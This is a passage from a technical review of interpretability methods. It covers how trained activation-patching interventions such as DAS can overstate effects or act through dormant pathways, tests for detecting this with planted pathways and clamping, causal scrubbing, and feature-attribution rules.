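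Most of the exceptions fit the explanation too. In 27 of the 28 cases where training with cross-entropy did not find a direction with a larger effect than the whole state, although one existed, the base's answer was the word "ever", which already had a very low probability. The strongest directions got most of their effect by making "ever" even less likely. That raises the log odds but hardly changes the probability of the source's answer, so it barely lowers the cross-entropy loss.

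Tanyel and Ayvaz also checked whether a second feature might be reducing the whole-state effect. The grammar tasks often change the noun along with its number, as in "senators" and "minister". When they changed only the number, the excess remained.

Testing on new examples, which Wu and colleagues recommend to guard against overfitting, didn't remove the excess either. With new sentence templates for the name task, the effect of DAS exceeded the total effect in all 13 models tested. A direction can produce too large an effect on every input, and testing on new inputs of the same kind won't reveal this. The median effect fell below the total effect on tests that changed the grammatical construction (0.45 times the total effect) or moved from film reviews to other texts (0.83 times).

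These experiments show that the objective determines how large the effect is. They don't show that squared error finds the right direction, because the direction it finds was trained to produce an effect of that size. An untrained direction can also have a larger effect than whole-state patching. Inside the network, the directions of the average change of state and the average gradient had summed effects of 0.88 and 0.93 times that of whole-state patching, while the direction halfway between them had 2.11 times the effect. The network's later layers make this excess possible, and the objective leads DAS to a direction that has it.

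A trained intervention doesn't always produce the predicted effect. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for the carried digit in four-digit arithmetic. The learned subspaces covered about half of a state of 4,096 numbers, yet intervening on them produced the exact answer the algorithm predicted on only 1.6% of new problems in one version of the model and 12.5% in another.

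### Effects at places the network does not use

Inside the network, patching the whole state at one word leaves the states at all other words unchanged, so it usually has less than the total effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the effect of whole-state patching separately at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence part, in six models with up to a billion parameters. DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them.

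At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output although patching the whole state had no significant positive effect, even together with one other part of the sentence. Most of these DAS effects were small, with a median of 4% of the total effect, but one in ten were 43% or more.

Much of the excess comes through attention. An attention head gives each earlier word a score, then converts the scores into weights that determine how much it takes from each word. If a word has a weight of 1%, its score must rise by about 4.6 for the weight to reach 50%. If the head doesn't respond to the difference between source and base at that word, whole-state patching leaves the weight roughly unchanged. But a learned direction can combine this difference with something the head does respond to, and so raise the weight.

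In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B processed the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it". Replacing the whole layer-10 state at "cherished" produced 9% of the total effect, while replacing only its component along the DAS direction produced 86%. Freezing all later attention weights at their base-run values reduced the DAS effect to 9% too.

Across all tested places, freezing attention removed 58% of the amount by which the DAS effect exceeded the whole-state patching effect. At the 4,300 places where whole-state patching had no effect, freezing removed 75% of the DAS effect. Whole-state patching kept 90% of its effect when attention was frozen, so freezing doesn't simply disable the network.

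This can mislead someone who uses DAS to trace where information goes. In one CausalGym task, the word "No" at the start of a sentence makes "any" a suitable continuation. Whole-state patching in Pythia-1b suggests that the relevant information leaves "No" after layer 3 and moves through later words. But at "No" in layers 6 to 8, DAS gives 1.1 to 1.4 times the total effect, while whole-state patching gives at most 6% of it. Freezing attention removes at least 97% of this DAS effect. The rest of the path that Arora and colleagues described matches whole-state patching.

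IIA can also be too high for this reason. At 8,800 of the 16,489 places, DAS had a significantly higher IIA than whole-state patching. But once whole-state patching gets every answer right, IIA can't show whether DAS has a larger effect, because it doesn't measure how strongly the model prefers the answer.

Tanyel and Ayvaz state several limits. Their theory works well at the last state, but inside the network it only partly predicts where the excess is largest, and at 4,894 places DAS exceeded the predicted maximum. They tested only models without instruction tuning, and inside the network they trained only single directions. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters gave similar results, but were tested on only three tasks. The rule that effects add up applies to perpendicular parts of a state, so it may not hold for sparse autoencoder features or non-linear maps.

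### Can a limit on the edit prevent this?

Forbidding large edits does not reliably exclude these effects. Patching a direction copies only part of the difference between two natural states, so the edit can never be longer than that difference. In the two-number example, the best direction moves the state by 2.57, while the source is 3.16 from the base. The patched state is also closer to the source than the base was.

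Requiring natural states may not help either, because the patched state (2.08, 1.50) may be natural if other inputs produce first numbers above 2. The patch is still not a valid test of the first number, because it should have written the source's value, 1, but wrote 2.08.

### Should whole-state patching have to show the effect too?

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting every learned effect next to the effect of whole-state patching at the same place. They also suggest that the theory of causal abstraction could require the network itself to produce the effect at that place. This requirement would exclude the direction with an effect of 2.08 and leave the experimenter nothing to train, but if applied strictly, it would also reject some real variables.

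Whole-state patching can miss a variable that is exactly where the alignment map says it is, such as B1 in the XNOR network. The earlier swap of B1 from (0, 0, 1, 0) into (0, 1, 1, 1) correctly gave C = 1. Replacing the entire first hidden layer also brings over B2, so the network gives the source's own answer, C = 0, which is the same as the base's. Whole-state patching also fails on the RAVEL benchmark, which tests whether a patch can change one fact about a city without changing the others, because it changes them all. Tanyel and Ayvaz avoid this problem by using tasks where the algorithm predicts the source's own answer. In the XNOR network, we could use (0, 0, 1, 1) as the source, which differs from the base only in B1.

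The effects of two variables can also cancel. Suppose a network rates films by adding a score for acting to a score for plot, so its weights are w = (1, 1). The source film has better acting but a worse plot than the base film, and the difference between their scores is Δ = (1, −1). Patching the whole state doesn't change the rating, but patching only the acting score raises it by 1. DAS would also choose the acting direction if it maximised the effect, because that direction lies halfway between w and Δ.

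In a dormant pathway, with w = (0, 1) and Δ = (1, 0), whole-state patching again has no effect, and the best direction has an effect of ½. Apart from scale, this case is the previous one rotated by 45 degrees, so measuring effects on these pairs alone can't tell us which we have. Tanyel and Ayvaz argue that cancellation can't explain the effects at their 4,300 places because the output receives only the net effect. That is true of what the network does on those pairs, but it doesn't show that a place holds no variable. To find out, we need pairs that differ in acting but not in plot.

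Redundancy causes a third kind of miss. If five words each hold a copy of a variable and the later layers take a majority vote, replacing one or two copies doesn't change the result. Tanyel and Ayvaz acknowledge that their comparison misses effects that depend on three or more parts of a sentence together.

The reference can also be too high. Replacing the states at two words mixes two runs of the model, and in Pythia-410m this had about 120% of the effect of replacing the whole input.

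Whole-state patching therefore seems more useful as a check on the size of a learned effect than as a condition every variable must meet. If the pairs differ only in the variable under test, and patching the learned direction has a larger effect than patching the whole state, that is a good reason to distrust the direction. If whole-state patching has no effect, the next step is to try other pairs and to patch more places at once.

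A learned effect of the right size can still be misleading. In the three-neuron network, patching the combined direction has exactly the same effect as patching the whole state, so comparing the two effects would not detect the problem. The comparison would detect only a direction trained to push the output further. When we patch from input 5 into input 1, the best such direction raises the output to about 9.3 instead of 5.

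## Telling harmful departures from harmless ones

In the three-neuron network, a tester can't identify the misleading patch from the size of its effect or its distance from the natural states. So a tester who finds that a patch has left the natural states still has to work out whether this matters. Grant and colleagues start with the changes that don't affect later layers.

### Changes that leave the output alone

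Let ψ stand for everything the network computes after the patched location, and let X be a set of states. A change v is in the behavioural null-space if adding it to any state in X leaves the output the same:

ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X.

Grant and colleagues consider such a change harmless to claims about ψ as a whole, but it can undermine a claim about the steps inside ψ. For example, the three-neuron network outputs 2·h2 + h3. Adding (0, 1, −2) to the state raises 2·h2 by 2 and lowers h3 by 2, so the output never changes. On an input of 1, the state goes from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 1, −1), and the output is still 1. But h3 is now −1, so the claim that h3 alone supplies the output is false for this state.

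Their main example is a variable that affects the output only through its sign. For instance, suppose a network outputs a if b is positive and 0 otherwise. Whenever b is positive in natural states, a and b are equal, so these states (a, b) lie on a line from (1, 1) to (5, 5). Copying b from (1, 1) into (5, 5) gives (5, 1). This combination never occurs naturally, but b is still positive, so the output is still 5.

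Grant and colleagues consider this departure harmless to the claim that a and b are the directions the network uses. It would matter to a claim about an intermediate unit that computes a + b, because that unit would drop from 10 to 6.

Whether the change is in the null-space also depends on X. The patch lowered b by 4, which makes no difference at (5, 5). At (1, 1), the same change would make b negative and the output 0. So a patch can be harmless where we apply it even if the same change would wrongly change the output elsewhere.

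### Testing the unnatural part on other inputs

Grant and colleagues turn the definition into a test, Algorithm 1, intended for cases where we are willing to call a departure harmless exactly when it lies in the null-space.

1. Find the natural states closest to the patched state, using only states of the class the patch should produce.
2. Fit a flat surface to them with PCA.
3. Find the point on this surface closest to the patched state, and subtract it from the patched state. The remainder, v, is the unnatural part.
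4. Add v to each of a varied set of natural states and record how much the output changes.
5. If the largest change is within a chosen tolerance, call the departure harmless. Otherwise, call it harmful.

Adding v to many states can reveal an effect that doesn't show up on the original prompt. But the test can still miss effects in contexts outside the evaluation set, and Grant and colleagues warn that the test may fail when a patch changes behaviour only in some contexts. They also say they have no principled way to classify harmful departures for every claim.

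The algorithm can also be too strict. In the sign example, the point on the line closest to (5, 1) is (3, 3), so v = (2, −2). Adding v to (1, 1) gives (3, −1), and the output falls from 1 to 0. The algorithm therefore classifies the patch as harmful, although the paper uses this kind of patch as an example of a harmless one.

It doesn't separate the two patches in the three-neuron network either. There, v changes the output by 3 for the misleading patch and by 2 for the patch on h3, which Makelov and colleagues consider correct. With any tolerance below 2, both count as harmful.

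### Threshold rules

*reward-lens* uses a simpler rule. It flags a patched activation if its Mahalanobis distance is above 2, then measures how much the patch changes the difference between two answers' scores. It labels the departure harmless if the change is less than 10% of the original difference, and pernicious otherwise. The reliability score is 1 minus the share of pernicious components, and the user gets a warning if it is below 0.7.

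Because a cut-off of 2 flags nearly every state in a large model, as we saw, the rule amounts to classifying every patch with a substantial effect as pernicious, including successful patches on real variables.

The reliability score also depends on how many irrelevant components the experimenter tests. If 10 of 20 components are pernicious, the score is 0.5 and the library issues a warning. Adding 44 components that do nothing raises the score to 0.84. The paper describes the check as only a partial mitigation.

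Other researchers report the departure without classifying it. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), which studies interference in merged models, measures how far its patch moves the state and how much it changes the output. It then argues that an effect from a hidden pathway would appear in one configuration and vanish or reverse arbitrarily in others. This is worth checking, but the trained direction in GPT-2's MLP showed that a dormant pathway can have a consistent effect.

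### Planting pathways to get a known answer

We can't tell how good these tests are without knowing which patches succeed for the wrong reason, and nobody knows that for an ordinary trained network. Liu and Chen solve this by adding dormant pathways to four pretrained models: GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B.

The experiments use two tasks with two possible answers each. In the agreement task, a model continues "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" or "is". In the gender task, it continues "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". The experiments include only pairs of prompts that the model already answers correctly, with a clear margin between the two answers' logits.

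A planted unit reads the input to an MLP some layers after the patched location. It measures how far that input extends in a chosen direction u, and fires only if the result exceeds a threshold b:

activation = ReLU(u·x − b).

Liu and Chen set b slightly above the largest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt. If that value is 4, for example, they might set b to 4.5. The unit is then 0 on every benchmark prompt, and the model's answers stay the same. But if a patch raises u·x to 5.5, the unit fires. They set the unit's strength so that when u·x exceeds b by one standard deviation, the margin usually moves by about 3.

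Each planted model gets 24 such units. Half of them read directions in which natural activity varies a lot, so a patch can trigger them by pushing too far in an ordinary direction. The other half read directions in which natural activity hardly varies. The units come in four families, which differ in what happens when they fire:

| Family | What a planted unit does when it fires | What looks unusual |
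|---|---|---|
| Silent | Pushes the output towards a word directly | A new unit that is normally 0 |
| Hijack | Drives one existing neuron | That neuron's value |
| Distributed | Drives 64 existing neurons | Those neurons' values |
| In-range | Drives 128 existing neurons but keeps each within its natural range | Only the combination of values |

To label a patch, Liu and Chen run it again with the planted units switched off. Suppose a patch originally produces the intended answer by a margin of 4. If the margin falls to 1, the planted units supplied most of it, but the model still gives the intended answer without them. Liu and Chen call this success "pathway-dominated". If the margin falls to −1, the model gives the other answer, and they call the patch a "wrong-mechanism success".

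They tested whole-state patches, mean-difference patches of various strengths, and several versions of DAS. In total they ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations, some of which used models without planted pathways for comparison.

### Distance is a poor guide to which successes are real

Liu and Chen compare detectors by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine success. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

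On the gender task, the nearest-neighbour distance and the local PCA residual had AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46, depending on the model and pathway family. Wrong-mechanism successes were therefore usually closer to the natural states than genuine successes were. On the agreement task, the AUROCs of these two measures ranged from 0.20 to 0.62.

Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can alter the decision through a planted pathway, whereas a patch that acts through the model's own mechanism often has to move the state further, as in the three-neuron network.

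The same distances look much better if we include patches that failed to produce the intended answer. Their AUROCs for identifying pathway-dominated decisions among all patches were 0.53 to 0.84. Only the successful patches serve as evidence for an algorithm, so these figures could easily give an experimenter false reassurance.

The distance measures showed another weakness in a small synthetic network. Liu and Chen set each detector's threshold so that it caught 90% of the patches that relied on a planted pathway. At that setting, the distance measures also flagged 93% to 100% of departures in the null-space, while Algorithm 1 flagged only 4%.

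### Clamping later neurons to their natural range

Liu and Chen propose to look at later layers instead, and to ask whether the decision survives when nothing there is out of the ordinary. Their measure is called Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC):

1. Run the model on natural prompts and sort them by its answer. For each answer, record the range of each later MLP neuron, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at either end.
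2. Apply the patch and note the answer and its margin.
3. Apply the patch again, but force every later neuron to stay within the range recorded for that answer.
4. Divide the margin lost in step 3 by the typical margin on natural prompts. If the margin does not fall, HPC is 0.

If a patch gives a margin of 4, clamping lowers it to 1, and the typical margin is 3, then HPC is 1. A departure in the null space that leaves later neurons unchanged has an HPC of 0.

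The earlier example of mean-difference patching shows why this works. Patched case 1 counted as an A only because of unit 3, which is always 0 on natural A's. Clamping unit 3 to 0 removes the whole score, and the answer goes back to B. In patched case 2, the units have the values of a natural A, so clamping changes nothing.

The same example shows that clamping can miss combinations of values that never occur naturally. Natural A's activate unit 1 or unit 2, but never both. If a patch set them to 0.25 and 0.5, each value would be within its range, so HPC would be 0. To catch such cases, Liu and Chen also tried a version that first moves each layer's activity to a flat surface fitted to the 30 most similar natural examples, then clamps it.

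The table gives the range of AUROCs among successful patches, over all four models and both tasks:

| Detector | A neuron leaves its range (silent, hijack, distributed) | Only the combination is unusual (in-range) |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour or local PCA | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Algorithm 1 | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| HPC | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
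| HPC with the fitted surface | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

HPC is clearly the best of these when individual neurons leave their range. When they don't, its one good result is 0.94 for GPT-2 on the agreement task, and it never exceeds 0.70 on the three larger models. The fitted surface helps in most of those cases, but no detector was reliably better than chance for Qwen on the gender task. Liu and Chen consider in-range pathways an open problem.

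Measuring how unusual the later activity was, without clamping it, gave AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.94 among successes for the three easier families. Clamping does better because later activity can be unusual without influencing the answer.

Single results can vary a lot. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics processor, wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 of 1,024 successes to 66 of 853, and HPC's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.76. The ranges above are averages over configurations, which should smooth out much of this variation.

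### Why the planted pathways suit the detector

Three of the four families push single neurons out of their natural range, which is what HPC is meant to detect. For the silent family, the test and the label are almost the same operation. A new unit's natural range is just 0, so clamping switches it off, and Liu and Chen also switch it off to decide which successes are wrong. They describe the three out-of-range families as a sanity check and treat the in-range family as the informative test.

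The test is also easier because all the pathways act through MLPs at the last token of the prompt, the only place where HPC clamps neurons. A pathway that ran through attention or an earlier token could escape the clamping. To save computation in the two largest models, Liu and Chen checked only every second layer, but they always included the layer with the planted pathway. Someone testing an ordinary network wouldn't know which layer to include.

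The natural ranges also come from the same prompts that determined when the planted units would fire. If these prompts cover only part of the model's normal behavior, a neuron activation that is normal on other text might seem out of range.

### DAS finds the planted pathways

The benchmark also tests interventions trained on models that contain a dormant pathway. On the gender task with the three easier families, DAS relied mainly on the planted pathways in 81% to 100% of its successes in every model. Its IIA would therefore give almost no information about how the model normally chooses between "he" and "she".

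On the agreement task, the share was between 0.2% and 7% in GPT-2, but between 47% and 76% in Qwen. Liu and Chen think DAS uses whichever route is easier, and that GPT-2's own signal for singular and plural is strong enough to compete with the pathways. The percentages depend partly on how strong Liu and Chen made the pathways. In-range pathways, which are harder to use, accounted for at most 38% of successes on either task.

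They then prevented DAS from using the 32 main directions of variation at the patched location and the direction it had found in the unmodified model, which should remove most of the genuine signal. On the gender task with the easier families, DAS still succeeded on 8% to 26% of examples, and 76% to 100% of those successes were pathway-dominated.

Training DAS on a clean model doesn't fully solve the problem. Liu and Chen also moved the state by up to four times the usual amount along directions that DAS had learned before they planted anything. In the two Pythia models, 39% to 63% of the resulting successes on the gender task were pathway-dominated. An experimenter who scales up a direction to get a clearer effect may therefore activate a pathway that the original patch would not have activated.

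A penalty on unusual later activity greatly reduced this reliance in GPT-2. The next section covers such penalties.

### What the test found in unmodified models

To see whether real models have the same problem, Liu and Chen ran HPC on the four models without planted pathways. They added the name task for all but Pythia-1.4B. They counted successes with an HPC above 1, which means that out-of-range activity supplied more than a typical natural margin. At most 0.8% of successes exceeded 1 in any model and task for whole-state patching, mean-difference patching and ordinary DAS.

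The restricted version of DAS was the most likely to use a strange route, so they tested it with different numbers of directions excluded. When they excluded only one main direction and the one DAS had already found, it succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples in Pythia-6.9B, depending on the task. None of these 2,232 successes had an HPC above 1. The simplest explanation is that the genuine signal extends beyond the excluded directions, as Wu and colleagues argued in their reply about GPT-2.

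Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. On the agreement task, 49 of its 154 successes (about 32%) had an HPC above 1 with one main direction excluded, and 47 of 155 (about 30%) did with four excluded. On the gender task, the shares were 14% and 12%. On the name task, no successes had an HPC above 1.

All of the flagged cases involved patches at the last token in layer 20. Whole-state and mean-difference patches there produced none, and ordinary DAS produced 2 in 808 successes. The model normally uses the neurons responsible, but these patches drove them beyond their usual values. The pathway is therefore not the fully dormant kind that Makelov and colleagues described.

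About 30% of the DAS successes in Qwen were flagged, but the restricted method succeeded on only 6% of examples in this setting, so the flagged cases make up about 2% of attempts. They are only candidate illusions, because nobody knows Qwen's true mechanism. Clamping can make later layers compensate, which may distort the lost margin, and only about half of the flagged cases stayed above 1 in the version with the fitted surface. Still, an experimenter should examine the flagged successes before using them as evidence.

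### What a clean result rules out

To check how much their test on unmodified models could have missed, Liu and Chen applied the same cut-off, an HPC above 1, to the planted models. It caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when single neurons left their range, but at most 2.6% for in-range pathways.

Suppose 1,000 patches succeed, but 100 of them rely on the wrong mechanism, half through in-range pathways and half through out-of-range ones. If the test catches 90% of the out-of-range cases and 1% of the in-range cases, it finds about 45 of the 100 and misses about 55. When the test doesn't flag a patch, that is decent evidence against an out-of-range pathway but almost no evidence against an in-range one.

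The cut-off can miss a visible pathway that decides the answer. If the typical natural margin is 3 and clamping lowers a patched margin from 1 to −0.5, the answer flips but HPC is only 0.5. It therefore makes sense to report both how often clamping changes the answer and how often HPC exceeds 1.

The number of clean successes can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Pythia-6.9B's 2,232 clean successes came from 36 configurations, and successes within a configuration share prompts and a trained direction, so they provide much less information than 2,232 independent trials would.

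A clean result shows that, on the prompts tested, the patched answer did not depend heavily on the clamped neurons going outside their natural ranges. The patch may still have bypassed the network's normal mechanism, because the answer could depend on attention, earlier words, or an unusual combination of individually ordinary values. Planting a few pathways of different kinds in the same network would at least show which of these the test can detect.

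As with the mean-difference patches, how much this matters depends on the claim. Unusual activity in later layers is a problem if she claims that the network uses a direction to choose its answer, but not if she claims only that the direction can control the output in the contexts she tested.

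## Keeping interventions close to natural states

Tests for harmful departures from natural states miss many of them, so several groups have tried to prevent departures instead. Some limit the values an experimenter may write into the network. Others correct the patched state afterwards, or train the intervention to stay close to natural states.

### Swapping only what the hypothesis treats as equivalent

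*Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 Redwood Research post by Chan and colleagues, starts from a hypothesis that matches parts of a network to steps of an algorithm. If the hypothesis is right, we can replace a part's activation with its value from any other input on which the corresponding step gives the same result. If a part plays no role under the hypothesis, we can use its value from any input. Causal scrubbing makes as many of these replacements as possible in one run and checks whether the network still performs as well.

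Suppose a network answers "true" if the first or second of three numbers is greater than 3. Under the hypothesis, part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part D combines the results. Part C and the third number do nothing. One scrubbed run on the input (5, 6, 7) goes as follows:

1. D should be true, so pick another input on which it is true, such as (8, 0, 4).
2. On that input A should be true and B false. Pick a new input for each, such as (9, 2, 1) for A and (1, 3, 9) for B.
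3. A should depend only on the first number, so keep the 9 and take A's other two numbers from a random input. Do the same for B, keeping the 3.
4. Compute C from another random input.
5. Let D combine the results, and compare its answer with the right answer for (5, 6, 7).

If C does affect the answer, the average loss over many such runs will usually rise.

Every value in a scrubbed run comes from a real input, but the combination of values may not occur on any real input. One of Redwood Research's tests combined up to 51 inputs in a single run. The theorem on swapping coordinates guarantees that such mixtures stay natural only if every combination of the parts' values occurs naturally. A drop in performance can therefore mean that the hypothesis is wrong, or that it left out a correlation the network relies on. Redwood Research would count that omission as a fault in the hypothesis too.

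That test used a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of brackets is balanced. The hypothesis was that two attention heads check that the sequence starts with an open bracket and has equal numbers of each kind, while a third checks the nesting. Scores were scaled so that 100% is the network's usual loss and 0% is its loss with shuffled labels. The hypothesis scored 88% with added detail about the first two heads, 84% with added detail about the third, and 72% with both. Adding detail lowers the score because more specific hypotheses allow more replacements. In a two-layer language model, a first hypothesis about how attention heads continue a repeated phrase scored 35%. A revised hypothesis that let information flow through more paths scored 86%.

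It is hard to say whether 72% or 86% is good. A few months later, one of the developers commented that they did not really know what such numbers meant, and proposed judging explanations by whether they help with another task, such as finding inputs that fool the model.

Even 100% can be wrong. Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, tested the method on small calculations whose workings they knew. In one, the right answer is 1 if two bits differ and 0 otherwise, but the model just returns the first bit. The false hypothesis is that it returns the second, so scrubbing keeps the second bit and randomises the first:

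| Input | Right answer | Model's answer | Usual error | Average error after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The average error is 0.5 either way, so the false hypothesis appears to explain everything. The same can happen with a model that does better than chance. Scheurer and colleagues therefore recommend checking the loss on individual inputs and being careful with models that perform poorly.

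An incomplete hypothesis can also pass the test. A network may have one part that applies a rule of thumb and another that suppresses the rule where it doesn't work. On inputs where the rule works, the suppression only hurts performance, so a hypothesis that ignores it can score too well. The dataset may also lack an equivalent text to swap in, for example when only one text has a particular name in the 12th, 45th and 317th positions.

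Causal scrubbing also makes only swaps that should leave the answer unchanged, whereas interchange interventions usually make swaps that should change it. When a reader suggested adding answer-changing swaps to causal scrubbing, someone replied that they might take the model so far off its distribution that even a correct hypothesis would fail.

### Moving a patched state back

Another approach is to let the patch write anything, then move the result to the nearest natural state. In the three-neuron network, which outputs 2·h2 + h3, every natural state has the form (t, 0, t). Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 should give 5:

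| What we patch | Patched state | Output | Nearest natural state | Output there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 | (3, 0, 3) | 3 |
| The combined direction | (3, 2, 1) | 5 | (2, 0, 2) | 2 |

Projection removes three quarters of the misleading patch's effect, but also half the effect of the patch on h3. An experimenter who expects 5 would count both projected patches as failures. The projected state also doesn't test h3 alone, because h1 has moved from 1 to 3.

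Projection also removed a real effect in case 2 of the mean-difference example from Grant and colleagues.

Grant and colleagues project onto the convex hull of a class, which contains every weighted average of the class's natural states, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. These averages need not be natural themselves. For example, if the natural states lie on a circle, the hull is the full disc, including the centre, where there are no natural states.

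A learned model of activations can follow such shapes more closely. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic examples, on one billion activations that Llama models computed on web text. They correct an edited activation like this:

1. Rescale the activation so that each number has a typical average of 0 and variance of 1.
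2. Mix it with an equal share of random noise.
3. Use the diffusion model to remove the noise in about 20 small steps.
4. Undo the rescaling.

More noise gives the diffusion model more freedom to correct the activation, while less noise preserves more of the edit.

For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, generated activations differ more from real ones than Luo and colleagues suggest when they call the two nearly indistinguishable. The Fréchet distance, which compares the averages and covariances of two sets, was 5.93 between generated and real activations, 6.91 between a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions and real activations, and 2.60 between two samples of real activations. The method does preserve unedited activations fairly well, since passing them through the noise and back raised the language model's loss by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for the autoencoder. When Luo and colleagues corrected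 steered activations in this way, the model wrote more fluently while expressing the intended concept just as strongly.

A corrected patch can produce fluent text and still not be a fair test of an algorithm. The diffusion model processes each token's activation separately, so the result may not fit the other activations in the run. It also has no information about which value the patch was meant to write, so it may undo part of the edit. Activations that are natural for web text may not be natural for the inputs a claim covers. A patching experiment that uses this method should at least correct some unpatched activations too, to measure the correction's own effect.

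### Training the intervention to stay close

DAS normally learns only from the network's output. Grant and colleagues add a term that rewards patched states for resembling natural ones. If a patch should leave one variable at u and another at w, they average natural states that have both values, and call the result the counterfactual latent vector, h_CL. For a patched state ĥ, the counterfactual latent (CL) loss is

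L_CL = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½(ĥ·h_CL)/(‖ĥ‖‖h_CL‖).

The first term penalises distance from the average, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction as the average. The total loss is L_DAS + εL_CL, where ε is the weight on L_CL.

The average can be a poor target. For example, suppose a swap in the XNOR network is meant to make the first pair match and the second mismatch. The natural states with these values are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), so h_CL is their average, (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5), which no input produces. A patch that produces the natural state (0, 0, 1, 0) has a CL loss of about −0.10, while one that produces the average has the lowest possible loss, −0.5.

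Grant and colleagues first added the CL loss to Boundless DAS on the price task. Few texts in the dataset had exactly the right values, so the researchers generated a suitable one for each patch. With small values of ε, the Earth Mover's Distance (EMD) between patched and natural states fell, while IIA stayed the same or perhaps rose slightly.

They then tried a version that compares only the parts of ĥ and h_CL in each variable's subspace and doesn't use the network's output at all. They tested it on a small classifier with ten classes, whose simulated states had two meaningful dimensions and 16 dimensions of noise:

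| Training objective | EMD in the meaningful dimensions | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Output only | 0.032 | 99.7% |
| CL loss only | 0.007 | 99.9% |

To test whether closeness has a practical benefit, they trained alignments on four closely spaced classes and tested them on four widely spaced ones, then swapped the two sets. Alignments trained with the CL loss transferred better. Over 30 training runs, IIA on the new classes was about 0.34 percentage points lower for every additional 0.01 of EMD in training, and EMD explained 73% of the variance. If the same relationship held for the experiment in the table, the reduction in EMD there would correspond to a gain of less than one percentage point in IIA. The 30 runs used three different objectives, so other differences between them may account for part of the trend.

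Grant and colleagues stress that reducing the EMD doesn't rule out patches that use a dormant pathway. EMD is an average, so it can fall even if a few patches still activate one. In the planted-pathway benchmark, patches that succeeded through the wrong mechanism were often closer to natural states than those that succeeded through the right one.

Liu and Chen therefore penalised unusual activity in the later layers instead. In GPT-2, nearly all DAS successes had relied mainly on planted pathways, and the penalty reduced that share to under 5%. It did not remove the false successes of the restricted version of DAS, presumably because that version had few genuine pathways to switch to.

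Bao and colleagues (2026) constrain the output. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, they argue that maximising a probability makes steering prone to overfitting. Their method, CDAS, matches the source run's next-word probabilities by minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions are from their average and is 0 only if they are identical. In the earlier example, where a patch raises the probability of the source's answer from 0.6 to 0.9, the cross-entropy loss falls from 0.51 to 0.11, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence rises from 0 to 0.06 if there are only two possible words.

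CDAS removes the reward for exaggerated effects, but matching the source's output can still leave the patched state unnatural. The combined direction in the three-neuron network gives exactly the source's output, so this kind of objective would not penalize it. Matching the source is also appropriate only when the patch should produce the source's answer. If we copy the partial sum from 4 + 5 + 6 into 1 + 3 + 5, the answer should be 14, not the source's 15.

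### Variables that always vary together

As in the puzzle about equal inputs, no patch that leaves the network in a natural state can distinguish two variables that are equal on every natural input. Redwood Research acknowledges that causal scrubbing can't distinguish perfectly correlated features, and that it can also accept hypotheses that confuse highly correlated ones.

Another example from Grant and colleagues shows both the benefit and the cost of forbidding other patches. A network answers according to the sign of

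y = h1 − h2 + ½h3 + ½h4,

where h1 and h2 are always equal on natural inputs and so cancel out. The base state is (1, 1, 1, 1), with y = 1, and the source state is (3, 3, −1, −1), with y = −1. Copying only h2 gives (1, 3, 1, 1), with y = −1. The network gives the source's answer, although h3 and h4, which normally decide it, have not changed.

If we allow only natural states, we avoid this misleading success, but we also can't discover that the network reads h1 and h2, since changing them together has no effect. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practice.

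### The same dispute about feature attribution

Researchers who explain a model's predictions from its inputs have argued over the same choice. They often use Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the input features. We reveal the features one at a time, in every possible order, and average how much each one changes the expected output. To do this, we need a rule for filling in the features we haven't revealed yet. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compare two rules:

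- The observational rule uses values that are likely given the revealed features, E[f(x) | S], where S is the set of revealed features.
- The interventional rule breaks the link between revealed and unrevealed features, E[f(x) | do(S)].

According to Chen and colleagues, Janzing and colleagues object that the observational rule can give credit to features the model doesn't use. Critics of the interventional rule reply that it evaluates the model on "impossible data points", such as a person whose age and date of birth disagree.

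Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice of rule depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict deaths from four measurements in a health survey, leaving out body mass index. The observational rule still gave body mass index some credit because it correlates with measurements such as waist size. That credit would mislead someone who wants to know which inputs the model uses, but it could help reveal that a model depends indirectly on a feature its designers excluded.

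They then compared the rules on two practical problems. In the first, applicants wanted to lower a bank model's estimate of their default risk. Changing the features that the interventional rule ranked highest worked much better than changing those that the observational rule ranked highest. This result was nearly guaranteed, because the experiment changed one feature at a time in a linear model, and the interventional rule ranks features by the effect of that change. In the second, 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated response to a drug. The observational rule found more of them because it spread credit over correlated genes, while the model used only some genes from each correlated group.

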